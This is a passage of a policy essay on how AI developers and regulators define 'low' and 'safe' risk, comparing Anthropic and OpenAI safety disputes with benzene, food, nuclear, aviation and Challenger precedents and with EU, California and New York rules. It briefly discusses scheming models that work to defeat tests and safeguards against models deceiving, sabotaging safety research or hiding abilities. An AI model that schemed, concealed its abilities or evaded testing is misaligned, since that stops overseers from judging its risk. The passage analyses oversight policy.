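The remaining dispute is about what the report ought to cover, and the idea of a metalinguistic negotiation fits it well. Anthropic gives the risk from "misalignment" its own section and an overall rating. If "misalignment" covers carelessness, the company has to estimate the harm from carelessness too. Mowshowitz worries that definitions built around a few example threats encourage people to treat those as the only threats that matter.

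Anthropic could defend the narrower scope by pointing out that the two problems need different remedies. A model that makes honest mistakes doesn't try to hide them, so ordinary testing has a good chance of finding them, while a scheming model may work to defeat the tests. Putting both into one estimate could hide a change in either. These are good reasons to estimate the two problems separately, but they don't justify leaving one out.

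How much the choice matters is a factual question. If deliberate harm from Juniper has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and carelessness adds only 0.001%, readers lose little when the developer leaves out carelessness. If carelessness adds 2%, a correct report of "0.1%" covers less than a twentieth of the danger. Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about a related question that changing the definition of a word can't settle. Anthropic claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz rejects that claim because he thinks ruling out eight listed dangers gives little evidence about dangers nobody listed.

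### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tests its models and which safeguards they need. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the framework.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports both sides of the argument for Fortune. OpenAI's safety framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards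 are necessary only when a model combines High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have that autonomy.

OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Calvin, who is also Encode's general counsel, read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

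We can apply Chalmers's test by replacing "the framework" with two rules. Rule 1 requires the safeguards for every model with a High cybersecurity rating. Rule 2 requires them only if the model also has long-range autonomy. If the Midas Project is right that the safeguards were missing, OpenAI broke Rule 1, and it also broke Rule 2 if the model had long-range autonomy.

The argument over James's squirrel would end there, because nothing depends on which meaning of "go around" the campers choose. In OpenAI's case the meaning matters, because a California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Violations can lead to fines, possibly of millions of dollars, so somebody has to decide which rule OpenAI had adopted. That is a question of fact as well as of words, and a lawyer would try to answer it from the text and the circumstances in which OpenAI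 wrote it.

For the same reason, the dispute doesn't fit Plunkett and Sundell's account very well. Calvin thinks the framework's words already have a clear meaning, so he isn't proposing a better one. He thinks OpenAI should have followed that meaning or changed the text before the release. OpenAI's clarification is closer to a negotiation, since in it the company says how it wants people to read the rule from now on. The clarification can set the reading for future models without showing what the rule required of this one.

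Even on OpenAI's reading, the two sides disagree about autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in its tests, and that the company's experts had confirmed this. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it used tests it believed could serve as proxies. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

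OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report in question, contains evidence for both sides. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the model's steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges that the security company Irregular used to test how well it could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.

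A model can have "improved autonomy" and still have "no long-range autonomy", just as a child can be taller than last year and still not be tall. But there is no standard here for how long a model must work alone, on what kind of task and how reliably, and without one nobody can say whether it has "long-range autonomy".

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it couldn't rule that level out. For autonomy, it treated a failure to demonstrate the ability as enough to skip the safeguards. Under the cybersecurity standard, it would have needed to rule out long-range autonomy first.

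OpenAI may have had a good reason for the difference. It may have thought that its tests and its experts' judgement came close to ruling autonomy out, or that wrongly skipping the autonomy safeguards would do less harm than wrongly skipping the cybersecurity ones. But if a company treats a 20% chance of one dangerous ability as enough to trigger safeguards, it should explain why a 20% chance of another isn't.

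When a rule is ambiguous, someone also has to bear the consequences. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before releasing the model. Courts often treat contracts similarly, reading an unclear term against the party that wrote it. Applying this principle to safety frameworks would give companies a strong reason to write clearly. They might also promise less, since SB 53 lets them choose most of what they promise.

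The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked. An investigator could decide what OpenAI's framework required in February 2026 without deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous.

### What is left in each case

| Dispute | Fact | Scope | Evidential standard | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic on "low" risk | How likely are the models to be misaligned, and would Anthropic's methods detect a higher risk? | Little disagreement | How much proof does it take to rule misalignment out? | What must Anthropic show before it builds or uses more capable models? |
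| Mowshowitz and Anthropic on "misalignment" | How much danger comes from carelessness and from threats nobody listed? | Should the estimate include incidental harm? | How sure must Anthropic be that its list of threats is long enough? | What should developers have to report? |
| The Midas Project and OpenAI on the framework | Which rule had OpenAI adopted, and how autonomous was the model? | Does the rule cover every model with a High cybersecurity rating? | Must OpenAI rule out autonomy, or only fail to find it? | Who should bear the cost of unclear wording? |

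METR's dispute with Anthropic is mostly about facts and proof, so better tests could settle much of it. Anthropic could answer most of Mowshowitz's objection about scope by keeping its definition and adding a separate estimate for harm that models cause through carelessness. OpenAI can rewrite its framework so the next High-rated model doesn't raise the same question, but it would still need to say how much autonomy counts as "long-range".

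## How do other fields decide what counts as safe?

OpenAI and the Midas Project had not agreed on a limit for "long-range autonomy". Legislators and regulators once had the same problem with "safe" in workplaces, food, nuclear power and aviation, and they wrote limits that range from a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each year to no risk at all.

### The benzene case

Benzene is a chemical in petrol and solvents that can cause leukaemia in people who breathe a lot of it. In 1978 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It hadn't found that anyone had developed leukaemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy for any substance that causes cancer was to assume that no level was safe unless there was clear proof otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

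In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "'safe' is not the equivalent of 'risk-free'", since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. Before setting a limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a "significant" risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly inhaling petrol vapour will be fatal to be significant. Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion containing these examples, and it left OSHA to choose a point in the millionfold gap between them.

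According to the industry's own evidence, exposure at the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is half the risk Stevens gave as an example of a significant one. OSHA lost mainly because it had relied on its general policy instead of finding that the risk was significant. In Stevens's view, the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with estimates of the risk.

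### Zero risk in food

Congress took the opposite approach to food. Under the Delaney clause of 1958, no additive "shall be deemed to be safe" if it causes cancer in people or animals. Scientists at the time couldn't identify a harmless dose of a carcinogen, so a ban seemed prudent.

The clause doesn't let regulators consider how large the risk is. In 1987 a federal appeals court applied a matching clause for dyes to a cosmetic colouring, even though the Food and Drug Administration had put the lifetime cancer risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion. In January 2025 the same agency withdrew its approval of the food dye Red No. 3 because the dye causes cancer in male rats, through a hormonal mechanism that the agency said doesn't occur in humans.

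In 1996, Congress replaced the Delaney clause for pesticide residues with a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The old rule could block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk while farmers kept using older, more dangerous ones. Regulators have generally treated a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as low enough to meet the new standard.

Food law and the benzene decision also differ over who has to prove what. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30% chance that a chemical is seriously harmful. OSHA couldn't restrict it in factories under Stevens's test, because serious harm isn't more likely than not. A company couldn't add it to bread either, because food law requires the company to show with reasonable certainty that the chemical is harmless.

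### Britain's three bands

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial risks. In 1986 a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) divides risks into three bands. A plant may not impose risks in the top band. Risks in the bottom band are so small that spending more to reduce them would be unreasonable. In the middle band, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", taking the cost into account.

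| Yearly chance of death | What it limits | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most a worker should face | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most a member of the public should face from a large plant | At least ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | New stations could achieve it, and inspectors could check it |
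| 1 in 1,000,000 | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable | About the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't change how people behave |

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry, suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000. HSE kept this only as a check for managers, because the average depends on who is counted. If 100 workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, also counting 400 office staff who face none lowers the average to 1 in 5,000 without reducing anyone's risk.

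HSE separates "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep reducing it. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. A miner's 1-in-1,000 chance of death each year may be within the tolerable limit, but few people would call the job safe.

### The American nuclear goals

American regulators licensed reactors for years without calculating the risk. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for doing so until 1975. Regulators instead made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection, without ever directly asking how safe was safe enough.

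The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 increased the pressure for an answer. The next year the commission's advisers proposed trial limits, using coal as one comparison. They cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. They proposed that a nuclear plant cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two. They also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

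In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted goals that compare the risk from a reactor with the other risks faced by people living nearby. As the NRC later restated them, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from a reactor at most 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. Accidents then killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so the first goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. That limit therefore rises and falls with the risk of other accidents, such as those on roads and in homes.

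The commission wanted its safety goals to define a level of safety "considered to be safe enough", as its secretary recalled (Chilk (1990), in *SECY-89-102*). The goals weren't a regulation, though they influenced later ones, and checking whether a plant meets them depends on calculations whose results can change a lot. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group critical of the industry, points to two Tennessee plants with the same design and operator. The calculated chance of an accident was about 13 times higher at one than at the other, until a recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two.

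### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation's best-known limit applies to any failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The average probability of each such failure should be about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to British officials working on Concorde in the 1960s.

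1. The officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures. Sharing the one in 10 million equally among them gives one in a billion each.

All three inputs are round numbers, and two are little more than guesses. The FAA has kept the result because aircraft designed this way have had a good record. It also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. And it doesn't accept a favorable calculation if experience shows that the failure can happen.

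### One meaning or several?

Much of the difference between these limits comes from their units. Suppose each of an aircraft's 100 possible catastrophic failures is exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The combined risk is then 1 in 10 million per hour, so someone who flies for 50 hours a year has a 1-in-200,000 chance of dying from one of these failures that year. That is 5,000 times the one-in-a-billion figure, and it falls between HSE's two lowest levels. Similarly, one in a million over a lifetime is about 70 times stricter than one in a million a year.

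The limits also serve different purposes. HSE treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable and a risk below 1 in a million as too small to worry about. Stevens was asking when a workplace is unsafe, and a workplace with less risk than that may still not be safe.

The differences that remain mostly have reasons behind them, which the four comparisons below bring out.

| | Who bears the risk? | Who benefits? | How well can people measure it? | Who decides? |
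|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | Workers | Employers, customers and workers | Fairly well at high doses, poorly at low ones | OSHA, under a law from Congress |
| Food additives | Everyone who eats the food | Mostly the makers | Mainly through animal tests at high doses | Congress, for anything that causes cancer |
| British nuclear plants | Workers and neighbours | Electricity users and workers | Well for equipment, poorly for human misjudgement | Parliament and the public, on HSE's advice |
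| US nuclear plants | Neighbours, under the 1986 goals | Electricity users | As in Britain | The NRC, under a law from Congress |
| Aircraft | Mostly passengers and crew | Largely the same people | Well for parts with long service records | Aviation authorities |

Workers are paid for taking risks and have some choice about it, which helps explain why HSE allows them ten times as much risk as the public. A food dye has almost no benefit for the people who eat it, so Congress gave up little by banning dyes that cause cancer. Some limits also reflect what engineers can achieve. HSE set a stricter limit for new nuclear stations than for other plants partly because new stations could meet it, even though a death from either would be equally bad.

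HSE used the same reasoning to set different limits for workers and the public, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended that reasoning beyond the nuclear industry. This shared reasoning counts against the idea that each industry has its own unrelated sense of "safe". The word may have a single meaning, acceptable risk, that is applied to different cases, or context may set the standard for "safe", as it does for "tall". The limits fit both descriptions, which may differ only in wording.

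The Delaney clause is the hardest case for this view because it bars additives that cause cancer even when the risk is 1 in 19 billion, which is about as acceptable as a risk can be. But Congress wrote that these additives shall not be "deemed" safe, and legislators tend to use that word when they want officials to treat something as true whether or not it is, so the clause is better read as a ban than as a definition of "safe".

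Somebody has to choose the limit a regulator enforces, and people disagree about who that should be. In the benzene case, Justice William Rehnquist objected that Congress hadn't told OSHA where on "the continuum of relative safety" to set the standard for substances with no known safe level. He thought Congress had to make that choice itself. Regulators' limits can't show how everybody else uses the word "safe", however.

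Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that American society largely settled earlier safety limits through broad democratic deliberation, whereas AI companies are now setting their own. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. The aviation limit doesn't fit this account well, since a few officials derived it from rough assumptions. But those officials worked for a public authority and weren't selling the aircraft, so the contrast with AI companies still holds.

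### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

A clear limit does little to protect people if those applying it keep moving it. A well-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint in its booster rockets, but the cold that morning had stiffened them, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints.

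*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how engineers came to accept damage to the rings that sealed the joints in the space shuttle's boosters. Under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned away 0.053 inches of one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, treated this as a departure from what the design allowed and investigated it. Tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, and there was a second ring behind it. The engineers concluded that the damage was an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew again.

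Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers analysed it, found a reason why the joint would still hold, and recorded the risk as acceptable. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot behind the first ring in a joint. That spring, gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the second ring. In response, NASA formally restricted further launches, but then waived the restriction for every flight that followed.

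Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision departed only slightly from the one before, and each successful flight made the damage seem more normal. On this account, the engineers followed NASA's procedures, which let them redefine what counted as acceptable without anyone having to break a rule or knowingly risk the crew's lives.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected to treating the uneroded rubber in the shuttle's O-rings as a safety margin. He argued that the rings weren't designed to erode, so the erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint. Feynman also found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

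A serious objection to Vaughan's account is that some engineers did not see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Morton Thiokol warned his managers in writing that the seals could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. A critic can say that these managers were under pressure to keep to a schedule and ignored a danger the engineers had pointed out.

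Vaughan can reply that the same engineers had gone along with the earlier flights, and that by January 1986 the managers had four years of paperwork calling the damage acceptable. This explains the years of drift well, but it is less convincing about the final night, when the managers had heard the warning. NASA normally expected its contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had to prove this one was unsafe. As with benzene and bread, weak evidence led to a different decision once the burden of proof moved.

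### Doing without failure statistics

The numerical limits for aircraft and nuclear plants depend on failure statistics. An engineer can estimate how often two valves will fail together because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years. Without such records, an engineer relying on testing alone would need about three billion hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours.

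AI developers can collect statistics on common failures. If Juniper's ransomware filter stops 3,000 realistic attempts in a row, its developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate their frequency, and one model's failure record may not apply to the next. So AI developers can't yet use the aviation limit, the nuclear goals or HSE's numerical bands the way those industries do. Stevens's test is less demanding, since OSHA could rely on cautious assumptions backed by reputable scientists, but it still requires some evidence of how large the risk is.

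*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* suggests that the three bands apply to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". A panel could sort AI risks into "unacceptable", "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable" by judgement. But without numbers, its members could agree on "tolerable" and mean different things by it, as Kent's board did with "a serious possibility".

Some safety rules don't depend on a failure rate. The Delaney clause bans any food additive found to cause cancer, however small the risk. A similar rule for AI would be a capability threshold that applies regardless of safeguards, such as a ban on any model that can write working ransomware.

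The FAA's rule against single failures looks more useful. If the filter is the only safeguard against a catastrophic attack by criminals, Juniper fails the rule however reliable the filter is. The developer would have to add a separate safeguard, such as staff who review suspicious accounts. The FAA also tells manufacturers to check that safeguards don't share a weakness. A trick that gets past the first filter might also get past a second one built from the same model.

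Regulators in the older industries also don't calculate probabilities when they lack the data. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilots' mistakes, and for some evacuation equipment it requires particular design features because nobody can work out the probabilities. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers rely partly on strict checks of how they designed and built it. HSE admitted in 1992 that it had too little data to predict how often nuclear operators would badly misunderstand what their plant was doing, but it thought analysts could still compare the defences of two plants and judge which was safer. AI reviewers could compare two versions of Juniper in the same way.

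The closest precedent for AI may be the American approach to nuclear reactors before 1975, when regulators assumed that a severe accident would happen and required a building that could contain it. But they could put an upper limit on what a reactor might release because they knew how much radioactive material it held, and nobody can yet do the same for the harm that a highly capable AI model could cause.

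## What do AI laws and standards require thresholds to say?

The European Union, California and New York require the largest AI developers to write their own risk thresholds and explain how they use them. Lawmakers could instead have set a limit by judgement, as Congress did when it banned food additives that cause cancer. Only the EU's rules require a developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable before releasing a model, and the developer still chooses what level is acceptable.

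### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could harm the public on a large scale. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, whose safety chapter is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta hasn't, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still comply with the Act, and signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies.

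A signatory must define risk tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For cyberattacks, Juniper's developer might define tier 1 as writing working ransomware, tier 2 as breaking into a small company's network without human help, and tier 3 as doing the same to a well-defended bank. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond the model's present abilities. The developer also describes the safeguards each tier calls for and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next tier.

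The developer then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the total risk are acceptable. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it can't proceed until it has taken measures such as adding safeguards or restricting access, and assessed the model again.

The code's glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria a developer uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable, which is circular because the glossary doesn't define "acceptable". The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail, but the code doesn't specify how large. Suppose tier 3 begins when Juniper breaks into five out of ten test networks. One developer might apply the tier 3 safeguards at two networks and another at four, and both would have a margin. To object to the second developer's margin, a regulator would have to argue that it isn't "appropriate",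 which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Developers may also express their estimates in words such as "moderate", so Kent's problem with "a serious possibility" can recur in a document that fully complies with the code.

The code is stricter about how developers justify accepting risks. Before releasing a model, they must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. If Juniper's developer wrote only "tier 3 not reached, therefore acceptable", the office could ask why the risk at tier 2 is acceptable.

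The code also uses "safe" comparatively. A developer can avoid some duties, including outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on tests of dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. In the second case, the reference model qualifies even if nobody has shown that its risks were acceptable, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think they were unacceptable.

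Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff can ask a developer what "moderate" means.

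### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train very large models. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires them to publish a framework describing how they define thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". They don't have to state what chance of a catastrophe they would accept, and the law bars them from releasing a model that crosses a threshold only if their own framework does.

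The law is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. The $100 million cyberattack that Juniper's developer worries about is too small to count unless it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Even a $2 billion attack might not count if a criminal supervised Juniper throughout. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a model poses a low catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, even if the model adds a good deal to ordinary cybercrime.

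SB 53 also partly settles the argument over baselines. It excludes the risk from information that people can already get in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so Juniper's developer can't excuse a recipe for a nerve agent by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same one.

Readers can't tell from the definition how probable a catastrophe must be to count as a "material" risk. A 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing 50 people probably would count. A 1-in-a-million chance might not, though it might if millions of people would die.

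A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own framework. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover would be $1.5 billion.

### New York's RAISE Act

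New York came closer than California to regulating how much risk is acceptable, but then backed away. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court would have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as the Supreme Court did with "significant" risk in the benzene case.

The amended law, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops that ban and copies most of California's wording, including the definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the New York Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original maximums.

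New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could still affect thresholds. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds, and a developer that wrote only "we proceed if risk is low" would have trouble arguing that it had done so. The law also lets a new office in the state's financial services department make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so that office might be able to clarify terms without a lawsuit.

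### Technical standards

The EU code allows developers to rely on international standards where these cover the same topics, and both state laws require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate such standards. A standard that sets a limit could therefore influence all three.

The best-known general standards don't set a threshold for acceptable risk. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 that helps organisations rank their risks but leaves them to decide how much risk to tolerate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, requires organisations to have criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, but leaves them to write those criteria. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard on AI risk management for the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk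 uses such as hiring.

### The September 2026 accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

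None of these commitments sets a limit on risk, and the auditors have no deadline. They may start a month before there are standards to audit against. Suppose Juniper's developer then adopts the standard "our filter blocks 95% of requests for ransomware", and the auditor confirms that it blocks 96%. The developer passes even though nobody has asked whether letting the other 4% through is acceptable.

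Commercial auditors have complained about a related gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that auditors who do the work properly need protection from competitors who don't. Both pieces come from people whose firms sell audits and would probably gain business from rules. Their worry is still reasonable, because a developer that can choose both the standard and the auditor has little reason to choose strict ones. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

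| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | US accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | Developer | Developer | Developer | No thresholds among the December commitments |
| Must the developer find the risk acceptable before release? | Yes | Only if its framework requires it | Only if its framework requires it | No such commitment |
| Largest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

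### When could "low risk" be illegal?

California and New York also prohibit developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models. The ban isn't limited to official reports, so it could cover an interview or a blog post. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

A judge can't decide whether "the catastrophic risk from Juniper is low" is false without deciding what "low" means. Suppose the developer's own experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2%. The verdict may then depend on whose use of the word the judge adopts (the evidence here is invented):

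| Whose meaning? | Evidence | Is "low" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | An internal guide defines "low" as under 5% | Yes |
| The industry's | Rivals use "low" only for risks under 1% | No |
| The public's | In a survey, most people say a 2% yearly chance of such a disaster is high | No |

SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to give the public "timely and accurate information". This favours reading a developer's terms as the public would understand them rather than as an internal guide defines them. But the guide would help the developer claim the good-faith exemption, at least if the developer had no reason to expect readers to misunderstand.

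The developer might argue instead that "low" is too vague to be false. American courts have rejected a similar argument about company shares. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors had told shareholders that a merger at $42 a share offered them a "high" value, and a jury found that the shares were worth $60. The Supreme Court held that such a word can be misleading, because people reasonably assume that directors have facts to support it. (The shareholders lost for another reason.)

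In *Omnicare* (2015), the same court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. One of its examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a court could find it misleading for Juniper's developer to write "our staff judged the risk to be low" without mentioning that "under 50%" was the lowest answer staff could give. Both cases concerned securities law, so they don't bind a court applying SB 53, but lawyers on both sides would probably cite them.

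The simplest protection is to give a figure with the word, as in "low (under 5% a year)". If the estimated risk is 2% a year, that description is accurate whichever meaning of "low" the judge prefers, provided the estimate is honest.

The ban might instead make developers say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that companies now have a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't stay silent, because they must publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. But they could use vaguer wording, since a prosecutor can test "under 5%" against internal estimates more easily than "low". Courts could remove that advantage by treating an unexplained label as misleading when the developer had a number and withheld it.

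### Who should set the level?

The best argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that they know their models. They see test results months before anyone else and can revise a threshold in a week when a new ability appears. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that the EU code lets developers choose their own threshold but makes them define it beforehand, which keeps them from adjusting it to suit a release. That is only partly true, because a developer can revise its framework if it records how and why.

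Developers also profit from releases, while much of the harm would fall on other people. SB 53 makes this worse in one respect, because it punishes a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a lax one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

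Standards bodies could give every developer the same measure. If one company's "tier 3" means breaking into a bank and another's means breaking into a business with much weaker security, nobody can compare their reports. A committee of specialists can define the tiers and update them faster than a legislature can. But its members have no special authority to decide how many deaths are tolerable. ISO and IEC define tolerable risk by the "current values of society", which engineers can't find out by testing a model.

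The strongest argument for having elected governments set the limits is that the people at risk never agreed to the risk. A patient whose hospital loses its records has no say in Juniper's framework but can vote. Justice Rehnquist thought that Congress itself had to make this kind of choice for benzene. Governments can also enforce a limit against a company that would rather ignore it.

Regulators may not be good at writing thresholds. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. In a statement printed with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice warned that this figure could soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people,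 which suggests that they doubted it could yet supervise developers properly.

The computing figure is a proxy for danger, and it went out of date because training methods and budgets changed. Those changes wouldn't make a limit such as "no model may add more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 50 people" out of date. Governments could therefore set the tolerable level of harm, standards bodies could decide how to measure it, and developers could supply the evidence. This follows the old division between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it, and gives each group the work it is best placed to do.

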